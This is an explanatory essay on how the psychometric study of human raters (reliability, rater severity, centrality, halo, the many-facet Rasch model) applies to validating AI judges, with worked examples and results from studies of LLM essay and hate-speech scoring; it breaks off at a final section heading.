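# What the study of human raters teaches about validating AI judges

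## Raters as measuring instruments

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates work such as a pupil's essay, a summary of a news article or another model's answer to a question. It may give the work a score or pick the better of two versions. Developers use AI judges to measure how good a model is, to supply feedback while they train one, and to label data in bulk, usually because human scorers are slow and cost money.

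Developers nearly always check an AI judge in the same way before using it. They draw a sample of the work, collect human scores for it, have the judge score the same sample, and compute an agreement statistic, a number for how closely the two sets of scores match. If the number is high, or about as high as it is between two humans scoring independently, they put the judge into use. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe how early papers on AI judges did this with correlations against the human scores in existing collections, and how the practice then spread. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. They report that the first figure given in the established benchmarks for judges is simpler, the percentage of verdicts on which judge and human agree. The human scores in such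 a check are called *reference labels*, a term that leaves open whether they are right.

Psychologists in education and industry have worked on much the same problem with human judges for about a century. Exam boards rely on markers, and employers rely on supervisors' ratings of their staff. Researchers who studied those scores came to treat each *rater*, meaning any source of scores, as a measuring instrument with faults. Some of the faults they found barely affect the usual agreement statistics.

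### Ten answers and four statistics

Suppose an expert and an AI judge score ten answers on a scale from 1 to 6, and the judge scores every answer one point lower than the expert does.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Exact agreement, the share of answers with identical scores, is 0, while the correlation is 1, its maximum. The Pearson correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Adding a constant to either set changes neither the covariance nor the standard deviations. The correlation therefore measures whether the two raters order and space the answers alike, but not how high or low they score them.

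Cohen's kappa starts from exact agreement and allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of identical scores, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. In the table, each of the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 makes up a fifth of the expert's scores and a fifth of the judge's, so pₑ is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. Since pₒ is 0, kappa is −0.19, which means agreement is slightly worse than chance.

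Plain kappa treats a gap of one point and a gap of five as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common choice for essay scores, weights each gap by its square:

weighted κ = 1 − (mean squared gap observed) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

The observed figure in the table is 1, since every gap is one point. Random pairing would give 5, the sum of the variance of the expert's scores (2), the variance of the judge's scores (2) and the square of the difference between their averages (1). Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Many developers would accept that value, but if the pass mark is 4, the expert passes six answers and the judge only four.

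The 0.80 also depends on which answers happened to be in the sample. If the expert had given five 3s and five 4s, and the judge had still scored every answer exactly one point lower, each variance would be 0.25, the mean squared gap expected by chance would be 1.5, and weighted kappa would fall to 0.33. Real ratings show the same dependence. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) examined machine-written news summaries that at least two trained people had scored from 1 to 7. The raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5 per cent of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.50, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute to the very large share of 7s.

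The choice of statistic can change how reliable an AI judge appears. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that percentage agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, with 85 per cent agreement corresponding to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance probably does not explain the whole gap, since 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. Their percentage also leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, and a kappa that includes those harder cases will be lower for that reason too.

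Correlation has the practical advantage of working across different scales. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that human annotators rated the summaries in SummEval, a standard collection of rated summaries, from 1 to 5, while later studies had AI judges score the same summaries from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100. Correlation still works here because it ignores units and starting points, which is also why it would be 1 for the judge in the table.

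### Edgeworth's true mark

The first person to analyse examiners in this way seems to have been Francis Edgeworth, an economist and self-taught statistician. In September 1888 Edgeworth read a paper to the British Association in Bath proposing that the theory of errors, which astronomers and physicists used for observations that disagreed, also applied to marks on essays. Edgeworth took the average judgment of competent critics as the true one and treated departures from it as errors. Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, traces the best-known equation in psychological measurement to that paper. Edgeworth also noted a difference from physics, in a passage quoted by Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025) in *The History of Educational Measurement*. Anyone who doubts a kitchen scale can use a finer one, but for intellectual merit "we have no atomic balance", so we have to rely on the mean of many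 rough measurements.

The equation is the core of the classical test model:

X = T + E

X is the observed score. T, the true score, is the average score that a piece of work would get over endlessly many ratings from a stated pool of raters. E is whatever one particular rating adds or takes away. The errors average zero and have no correlation with T, so the variances add up: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work:

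reliability = var(T) / var(X)

The statistician Truman Kelley published the ratio in 1924. If the true scores of a batch of essays have a variance of 3 and the errors of a single rating have a variance of 1, reliability is 3/4, or 0.75. Two such ratings with independent errors will also correlate at 0.75, because they share only the true score, so researchers can estimate reliability without observing true scores. Averaging four such ratings cuts the error variance to 1/4 and raises reliability to 3/3.25, about 0.92. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown had each published the general formula for the gains from lengthening a test, and Clauser and colleagues cite a 1927 study showing that it also predicts the gains from adding raters.

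However, the ratio contains only variances. Subtracting one point from every score, as the judge in the table does, changes none of them, so reliability stays the same.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), Edgeworth compared the marks that two examiners gave to the same 400 English compositions. The average mark was 227, and the typical gap between the examiners (the root of the mean squared difference) was 67. One examiner marked about 20 lower than the other throughout, a difference Edgeworth called a "personal equation", after the astronomers' term for an observer's habitual error. Correcting for this difference reduces the typical gap only to about 64. Most of the disagreement therefore varied from one composition to the next, and the steady difference in strictness accounted for less than a tenth of the squared gap.

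Edgeworth thought that the constant part perhaps shouldn't count at all, since it lowers every candidate's mark equally and doesn't change their order. This is correct for a competition in which one examiner marks everybody, but not when there is a fixed pass mark or when different examiners mark different candidates. Similarly, if an AI judge scores every answer one point too low, the error doesn't affect how it ranks two models on the same questions, but it can fail a model that should have cleared a threshold.

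Averaging more ratings reduces *random error*, in proportion to the square root of their number, but leaves *systematic error* unchanged. Edgeworth's 1890 paper contains an example of each, from questions put to acquaintances to test whether estimates follow a regular law. When 96 people guessed Edgeworth's weight, roughly half were off by at least five pounds, but the mean guess was 151 pounds, which was correct. Eighty people estimated how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a gold sovereign, and half of their answers were above 50. The true number was about 6, and asking eighty more people would not have brought the median anywhere near it.

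Whether an error averages out depends on what one averages over. A single examiner's strictness affects all 400 compositions, but its effect would shrink if many examiners, some strict and some lenient, scored each composition. A bias shared by the whole pool, like the one about the sovereign, would not shrink. In the classical model it becomes part of T, because T is defined as the pool's average. This is a problem for AI judges because one model often scores everything. Averaging repeated runs of that model reduces the effect of its run-to-run variation but not of its strictness.

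### From grading scandals to named faults

Early studies in American schools gave grading a reputation for unreliability. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two pupils' English papers to teachers at 200 schools and analysed 142 replies. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that marks for a single paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points on a 100-point scale, and that 22 teachers failed a paper that the pupil's own teacher had passed. *What We Know About Grading* reports that the next year Starch and Elliott found still larger disagreements over a mathematics paper, and larger ones again over history. Brimi repeated the exercise with teachers from a single school district who had all taken the same training in assessing writing. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave the same essay marks ranging from 50 to 96.

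Those ranges are less informative than they look. A range depends only on the two most extreme teachers, and it tends to widen as more teachers are added. More seriously, a teacher who marks only one essay and gives it 50 may be strict with everybody, may have disliked that essay, or may have been tired. To distinguish these explanations, each rater must mark many pieces of work and each piece must have more than one rater, as with Edgeworth's 400 compositions. Still, the studies made it hard to keep treating a mark as a fact about the pupil alone. After having people grade ten American authors, Wells (1907) had already concluded in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* that the method was "as much a measure of the judges as of the judged".

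Industrial and military psychologists named the particular faults of raters in the 1920s and 1930s, when they were studying ratings of employees and soldiers. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) covers this history. *Severity* is a rater's tendency to give the same work lower scores than other raters do, and its opposite is leniency. *Centrality* is a tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale, as when a hotel guest gives three stars out of five to both terrible and excellent hotels. *Halo*, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920, occurs when an overall impression pulls a rater's scores on separate qualities together, so that a manager who likes a cheerful employee also rates that person's bookkeeping highly.

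*Drift* is a change in how a rater scores from one occasion to another. It is not among the faults that Saal and colleagues reviewed, but teachers know it well. Brimi quotes the writing teacher Peter Elbow, who admitted to finding more mistakes per page every year because he got better at spotting them while each new class was as unskilled as the last. In an example from Edgeworth, a London schoolteacher, Mrs Bryant, re-marked forty geometry papers after some weeks, and Edgeworth had to correct for a difference of scale between the two sets of marks before comparing them.

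Researchers studying the same rating error often measured it differently. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than twenty articles from the mid-1970s and found four ways of computing halo and three of computing leniency or severity. The most common leniency index compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale, so a supervisor whose staff were good at their jobs would count as lenient even if the ratings were accurate. A claim that a rater, human or AI, is severe or shows halo therefore means little unless we know how severity or halo was calculated.

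### Reliable and wrong

*Validity* is how far evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is said to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but still gives the wrong temperature.

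Raters who agree may share more than a constant error; they may all be measuring the wrong thing. *Thorndike and Wood*, a short history of early testing, describes how the test researcher Ben Wood considered the true-false test a model of objectivity, because any competent person with the key will give a paper the same mark. Wood also conceded that such a scale might not measure what it should. Perfect agreement between markers does not establish that a true-false history test measures understanding of history.

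AI judges can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues had judges compare the same pairs of answers several times, and in both orders. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But the position of an answer in the prompt also influenced both judges. With the order swapped, they should have chosen the first answer half the time, but their rates were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from that. Repeating the comparisons in a fixed order would have kept producing the same verdicts. The experimenters detected the bias by changing the order, which should have made no difference.

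## Severity and use of the scale

In the ten-answer table, the judge scored every answer one point below the expert, so comparing their averages was enough to find the difference. Averages are only comparable when both raters scored the same work, and exam boards can rarely afford to have markers score the same essays. If a marker's average is low, the marker may be strict or may have had weak essays. Psychometricians separate these two explanations with a model that estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together.

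### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of tests in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, extended it with a term for the severity of the judge. For scores in ordered categories, the many-facet Rasch model is:

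log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − thresholdₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. The left side is zero when the two scores are equally likely and positive when the higher one is likelier. Its unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. The terms on the right are:

- Quality, which belongs to the piece of work and is the same whoever scores it.
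- Criterion difficulty, which is high for criteria on which good scores are hard to get. Grammar may be harder than overall impression, for example.
- Rater severity, which is how much more quality this rater requires than a rater at zero before the higher score becomes as likely as the lower one. Only differences between raters have a meaning, so the analyst has to choose the zero, usually the average rater or a human reference.
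- The threshold, which is the extra difficulty of the step from score k−1 to score k.

Suppose the only categories are pass and fail, and the criterion difficulty and the threshold are both 0. If a judge of severity 0 rates work of quality 1, the log-odds of a pass are 1. The odds are then e, about 2.72 to 1, so the probability of a pass is 2.72/3.72, or about 0.73. If a judge of severity 2 rates the same work, the log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, and the probability falls to about 0.27.

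The same difference in severity matters less for very good work. The two judges pass work of quality 5 with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95. Severity that is constant in logits therefore doesn't lower every score by the same number of points.

The model can estimate severity only if the raters' essays overlap. When raters A and B score the same essay on the same criterion, subtracting one equation from the other removes quality, difficulty and threshold, and leaves only the difference between the two severities. If A and B have no essays in common, we could add one logit to both B's severity and the quality of every essay B marked, and the model would predict exactly the same scores. The model can also compare A with C indirectly, if A shares some essays with B and B shares others with C.

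In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes analyses an exam in German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained specialists marked 307 essays on four levels, numbered 2 to 5. Two raters marked each essay, and one of the eighteen also marked two essays from each colleague's pile so that all the raters could be compared. The raters' severities spread over 4.64 logits, about a third of the spread in the examinees' proficiency. For the same essays, the strictest rater would give an average of 3.00 and the most lenient 4.23, a difference of more than one level.

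High agreement between two of these raters could simply mean that they were equally strict. Raters 13 and 16 gave identical levels to 60 per cent of the essays they shared, and their levels correlated at 0.84, but they were the two strictest of the eighteen. One examinee rated by both averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The model's estimate for a rater of average severity was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Adjusting everyone's score this way would have moved 53 examinees (17 per cent) to a different level, even though adjusted and unadjusted scores correlated at 0.96.

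### Consistency, centrality and disordered thresholds

A severity estimate is a fair summary of a rater only if the rater is consistent, and fit statistics check this. For each rating, the model gives an expected score and a standard deviation. If the expected score is 3.2, the standard deviation is 0.8 and the rater gives a 5, the standardised residual is 1.8/0.8 = 2.25. *Outfit* is the average of a rater's squared standardised residuals. *Infit* is a weighted average that is less affected by a few very unexpected scores. Both should be close to 1, and a common rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5.

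An infit value well above 1 means that the rater's scores are more erratic than the model predicts. A value well below 1 means that they are too predictable, perhaps because the rater avoids the ends of the scale, gives every criterion the same score or copies a colleague. Extremely severe raters can still fit the model well. Raters 13 and 16 had infit values of 0.82 and 0.93 because they were consistently strict.

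Low infit is only indirect evidence of centrality. A central rater's scores vary less than other raters' scores on the same work, because the rater leaves the middle categories only for unusually good or bad work. If the analyst estimates separate thresholds for each rater, a central rater's thresholds in the model are far apart.

Two raters of severity 0 might use a scale from 1 to 3 differently. The first has thresholds at −1 and +1, and the second, who is central, has them at −3 and +3. For work of quality 2, the first gives the top score with probability 0.72 and the second with probability 0.27. For work of quality −2, they give the bottom score with the same probabilities. On a batch with as much good work as bad, the two raters would have the same average, so a check for severity alone would not detect the difference.

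Thresholds should normally rise from each step to the next, since "strongly agree" ought to take more than "agree". If they don't, they are *disordered*. If the two thresholds on the scale from 1 to 3 are +1 and −1, for example, the middle score is never the most likely one, and its probability peaks at 0.16, for work of quality 0. Raters are in effect jumping from 1 to 3, and the scale has fewer working categories than its labels suggest. Analysts usually respond by merging categories. But disorder may not always mean that a scale is faulty, because the mathematics of the model does not require thresholds to be in order, as the Council of Europe chapter notes.

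### Training makes raters consistent, not alike

The usual remedy for differences in severity is to train the raters. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, followed 16 raters, half of them experienced, who marked overlapping sets from 60 essays before and after training. Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed that gap and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

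A review by Eckes lists other studies in which severity differences survived training, including Lumley and McNamara (1995), and cites one in which they lasted for three years. *Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies from across psychology, attributes an average of 37 per cent of the variance in scores to rater bias and concludes that training reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. That figure includes raters' differing opinions of the same person as well as differences in severity. Bias was negligible when raters only had to count something.

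John Linacre, who developed the many-facet model, preferred to treat raters as independent experts whose perceptions barely change with retraining. He wanted to measure their severity and correct for it, and thought that trying to make them identical was the wrong aim. In 1996, the language tester Tim McNamara similarly advised training raters to be consistent with themselves, accepting stable differences between them, and compensating for those differences afterwards.

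Pressing raters to agree is risky because they may settle on superficial features that are easy to agree about, or start to imitate each other, in which case the second rating adds little information. Correcting for severity also has a limit, since it only moves scores to the level of the average rater and doesn't remove any bias the whole pool shares.

### Twelve AI judges and 2,377 essays

AI judges suit this approach well because they are cheap enough for every judge to score every piece of work. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) registered the hypotheses and analyses in advance, then had twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 2,377 essays three times each, at a cost of about $460. The essays included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, where an essay can earn up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a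 maximum of 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which each essay has scores from two trained raters. One model became unavailable during the study, so only eleven judges scored the English essays.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Spread evenly over the five competencies, that is 44 points on each, slightly more than one 40-point scoring step. The correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Five of the twelve judges illustrate the pattern:

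| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation but differ in severity by 149 points. Severity affects quadratic weighted kappa, but we can't infer a judge's severity from its kappa. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 177 points lower than Llama 3.3 70B, yet their kappas are nearly the same. It also has nearly twice the kappa of Nova Lite, which is equally strict.

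The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and the collection doesn't record who gave them. This makes the zero point uncertain, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not be 189 points stricter than a proper ENEM marker. The 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on the zero point.

On all four English essay prompts, every judge was stricter than the humans. The gap between the strictest and the most lenient judge was 15 to 33 per cent of the score range, depending on the prompt, while the two trained humans' averages differed by about 1 per cent. Because a range tends to widen as raters are added, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the two humans'.

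I would not take 1 per cent as typical of trained humans, however.

The eighteen raters of the German exam had also been trained, and their severities spanned 41 per cent of the score range (1.23 points on a scale from 2 to 5). Human raters can evidently differ as much as this panel of models did, although two of them can also be very close, as the ASAP pair was.

The judges' severity also depended on the wording of the instructions. Sunkavalli rewrote the scoring guide in each language and checked whether the judges kept the same order from lenient to strict, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.89 in Portuguese, which passed the registered criterion of 0.8, but only 0.56 in English. Of the 55 pairs among the eleven judges, roughly 3 changed order in Portuguese and 12 in English. The spread in severity was more stable,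 going from 33 to 26 per cent of the range on the English prompt used for the check. The evidence that AI judges differ a lot in severity is therefore stronger than the evidence that a particular model is strict.

One could object that the Rasch model fits these judges badly. Infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so their scores were far more predictable than the model predicts. Sunkavalli's explanation is that each judge gave all five competency scores in one reply and the scores moved together, whereas the model assumes they are independent once quality and severity are accounted for. One might instead suspect that the scores were so predictable because the judges behave almost deterministically.

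Either way, the main result holds because it doesn't depend on the model. Every judge scored every Portuguese essay, so the differences between their average scores measure severity, and the raw averages put the judges in the same order as two ways of fitting the model. The estimates in logits are less trustworthy, and the two fitting methods gave different spreads. In a study where judges scored different essays, raw averages alone could not measure severity, so poor fit would be a more serious problem.

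### What calibration repairs

Sunkavalli's registered test did not find that these large differences in severity affect which judge agrees best with humans. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by weighted kappa with and without the correction. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed order, but the largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could detect only reversals of about 0.11 or more, so smaller ones remain possible.

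Severity matters much more when the scores themselves count. The simplest repair is to have humans score a few anchor essays, calculate the judge's average difference from them, and add it back to all of the judge's scores. Averaged over the twelve judges, this reduced the typical error on new essays (the root of the mean squared difference from the human score) as follows:

| Anchor essays | Typical error, in points of 1,000 |
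|---|---|
| none | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

The gains stop early because anchors correct only a judge's average offset from the human scores. A judge's mean squared error is the square of that offset plus the variance of its differences from the human scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the root mean squared error is 243 points and the offset is 189, which leaves √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points, that no constant can remove. This remainder averages about 160 points across all twelve judges. The standard error of the estimated offset is about 160/√10, or 51 points, with ten anchors and 16 points with 100. At 100 anchors, the correction removes nearly all of the offset, but the 160 points remain. Some of that remainder must be error in the human scores, but one human score per essay is not enough to tell how much.

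Essays that passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's made up 56 per cent of the set when the pass mark was 600. Calibration on 100 anchors cut this to 10 per cent but raised the share that only Nova Lite passed from 1 to 16 per cent, so the two decisions still differed for about a quarter of the essays. On one of the English prompts, where a second human rater served as the standard, uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11 and 86 per cent of all essays, compared with 4 per cent for the first human rater.

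Adding a constant to the judges' scores also can't correct centrality, and some of their remaining error looks like centrality. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this pattern comes from sorting essays by an imperfect human score, because the lowest scores include many essays that the human underrated. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English essays by sorting them by one human's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other human's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four prompts, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth.

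Linear equating, which adjusts the spread of a judge's scores as well as their average, reduced the typical error to 154 points. The improvement over a plain offset was too small to distinguish from chance. A more flexible method that matches the whole distribution of scores had a larger typical error, 178 points, because 100 anchors were too few to estimate the distribution well.

The range of a scale can also change how a judge uses it. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's, falls when one rater is stricter. The correlation between the average model score and the average human score was 0.85 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.81 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.84 on the 0 to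 100 scale. These differences are small, and the 0 to 10 scale did best on the MT-Bench items. The effect was clearer within some models, which scored the same open-ended items inconsistently across scales. On MT-Bench, Mistral 7B's agreement with itself across the three scales was only 0.48.

### Whether a human scale works for models

Calibrating a judge against human scores assumes the categories mean the same thing to both. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this assumption on hate speech, using a collection of 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people. For each comment, raters answered ten questions, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The collection's creators had used a Rasch model to combine the answers into a single scale of hatefulness.

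Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same questions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. A severe rater here is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they called comments hateful more readily. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, had a severity of −0.76. Its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about twice those of a rater at zero.

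If the models were nine people picked at random, all nine would fall below the median only about once in 500 tries. But models with similar training are not independent draws, and they may share a bias that averaging their scores would not remove.

The difference varied by question. The models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech overall, but they were generally less likely than their overall severity would predict to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. About 88 per cent of both humans and models agreed that one comment about violence against disabled people was violent, but 75 per cent of the humans called it genocidal, compared with 11 per cent of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that models read the severe questions more literally. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of scores for school writing, describes a similar case in which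 a model matched a human expert's overall severity but was more lenient on ideas and stricter on language conventions. In both studies, a single severity figure or offset would hide these differences.

The models also used the answer categories irregularly. For the questions on dehumanising language, violence and genocide, their thresholds were in no consistent order. Yet the models agreed well with each other. On violence, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected agreement statistic with a maximum of 1, was 0.76. Raters can evidently agree on their answers even when some of the categories add no useful information.

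This is only partly a fault of the models. The collection's creators had to repair the human ratings too, merging the five answers to each of those three questions into two. On the question of whether a comment was humiliating, the models' thresholds were in order, although the human answers had needed merging.

When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone, it ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the most severe questions were further apart than on the human scale, and the questions about dehumanising language and about hate speech overall swapped places in order of difficulty. The human scale therefore seems to transfer well enough for ranking comments, but it is less safe for deciding whether a comment has reached a particular level, especially near the top.

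Agreement was weaker for news summaries. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to the ratings of eight humans and another to those of 17 small open models. All of them had scored the same 1,600 summaries from SummEval. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37. Leaving out the smallest models raised it to 0.41, and then also keeping only the three experts from the human panel raised it to 0.69. Much of the apparent disagreement between humans and models therefore came from the choice of humans.

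Cong and colleagues used a model that accounted for summary quality, rater severity and criterion, and measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion were from its predictions. These gaps correlated at only 0.15 between humans and AI judges, so the two groups' ratings were hard to predict in different cases. The AI judges' ratings were least predictable on factual consistency with the article, and the humans' on coherence.

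However, each separate fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, so even if all 17 models had been a point stricter than the humans, the two sets of severities would not have shown it. Cong and colleagues also forced the thresholds to be in order, so their analysis could not have detected the kind of disorder that Sachdeva and Boudol found.

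## Halo

In the essay audit, the five competency scores in each AI judge's reply rose and fell together more than the Rasch model allows. Edward Thorndike described a similar pattern in 1920 in ratings of American army officers and aviation cadets, whose superiors scored them separately on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on selecting staff, quotes some of his correlations. When one judge rated 137 cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Across eight judges, general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67 with ability as a flyer.

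Thorndike thought such figures were too high and too even. Physique has little to do with intelligence, yet ratings of the two correlated almost as strongly as ratings of intelligence and leadership. Random error usually lowers a correlation, so the true correlations would have to be even higher than those between the ratings. Thorndike attributed the pattern to halo, meaning that the raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior. According to Saal and colleagues, Harold Rugg reached much the same conclusion about army ratings in 1922 and recommended averaging several judges, although averaging doesn't remove an impression the judges share.

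### True and illusory halo

Thorndike's argument works because we have a fair idea of how physique and intelligence are related, but for most pairs of criteria we don't. Pupils who organise their essays well may also have better grammar, since both improve with practice. A high correlation between those two scores could therefore come from either halo or accurate rating.

In a 1981 review, the psychologist William Cooper distinguished *true halo*, the correlation that the qualities being rated really have, from *illusory halo*, the correlation that the rater adds. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, call illusory halo "halo error". If organisation and grammar really correlate at 0.6 and a rater's scores for them correlate at 0.7, only the difference suggests halo error. If we don't know the true correlation, we can learn very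 little about halo error from the 0.7.

This affects most of the ways in which researchers have measured halo. The four that Saal and colleagues found were:

- The correlations between criteria across the people rated.
- The number of factors that a factor analysis finds in those correlations, with fewer factors taken to mean more halo.
- The spread of one rater's scores for one person across the criteria, with a small spread taken to mean halo.
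- The interaction between rater and person in an analysis of variance, meaning how far a rater's overall opinion of someone differs from what the rater's severity and the other raters' scores would predict.

The first three respond to true halo as well as to error. Only the last compares a rater with other raters of the same people.

Observed correlations are also a poor guide to true halo. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988) reports an experiment in which people rated sets of videotapes whose true correlations between qualities varied widely. Only extreme differences in those correlations produced reliable differences in the ratings. The raters overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small.

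Halo may not be a stable habit of the rater. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) tested whether the raters who showed the most halo on one occasion also showed the most on another. The average stability coefficient was 0.20 when the behaviour they watched changed, and 0.18 when the people they watched changed too. If AI judges are similar, the halo measured on one set of essays won't predict much about the halo on the next.

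In *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (1992), Balzer and Sulsky pointed out that researchers had no agreed definition of halo. A year later, Murphy, Robert Jako and Anhalt reviewed the subject in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993). They argued that researchers had not separated true from illusory halo and that it was often unclear what harm halo did. They proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

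One disagreement about the definition of halo matters for AI judges. Saal and colleagues describe a distinction that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson drew in 1977. Under the weaker definition, a general impression affects the rating of a quality only when the evidence about that quality is ambiguous. Under the stronger one, it changes the rating even when the rater has enough evidence to judge the quality separately. Establishing the stronger version requires an experiment, such as adding spelling mistakes to an essay and checking whether the score for its ideas falls.

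### Correlating what is left over

The residual method tries to remove true halo by using other raters' scores to estimate how good each piece of work is. It has four steps:

1. Fit a model, such as the many-facet Rasch model, to the scores of all the raters together.
2. Calculate the score that the model predicts for every essay, criterion and rater.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score to get the residual, which analysts usually standardise as they do for infit.
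4. For each rater, correlate the residuals on one criterion with the residuals on another across all the essays, then average over the pairs of criteria.

Suppose two raters of average severity read four essays and give each one a score out of 20 for ideas, for organisation and for grammar. For each essay, a model fitted to a large panel predicts the same score on all three criteria. The table gives each rater's scores, with the residuals in brackets.

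| Essay | Predicted | A: ideas | A: organisation | A: grammar | B: ideas | B: organisation | B: grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 (−1) | 5 (−1) | 7 (+1) | 7 (+1) | 8 (+2) | 7 (+1) |
| 2 | 10 | 11 (+1) | 9 (−1) | 9 (−1) | 9 (−1) | 9 (−1) | 8 (−2) |
| 3 | 14 | 13 (−1) | 15 (+1) | 13 (−1) | 12 (−2) | 12 (−2) | 13 (−1) |
| 4 | 18 | 19 (+1) | 19 (+1) | 19 (+1) | 20 (+2) | 19 (+1) | 20 (+2) |

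In the raw scores, the average correlation between criteria is almost the same for both raters, at 0.97 for A and 0.99 for B, because the essays differ so much in quality. But all three of A's residual correlations are 0, whereas B's are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.87. When B scores an essay's ideas higher than predicted, B tends to score its organisation and grammar higher than predicted too.

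The method can't identify the cause. B may have liked essay 1 for an irrelevant reason or noticed a merit that the panel missed. Two criteria, such as spelling and punctuation, may also be related in ways that overall quality doesn't capture, and this would also appear as halo.

The result also depends on which other raters the model includes. If we fit it to A and B alone, the estimated quality of each essay becomes the average of their six scores, so B's own scores help set the prediction. Their scores haven't changed, but B's average residual correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.46, and A's falls from 0 to −0.23.

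### One audit, two answers

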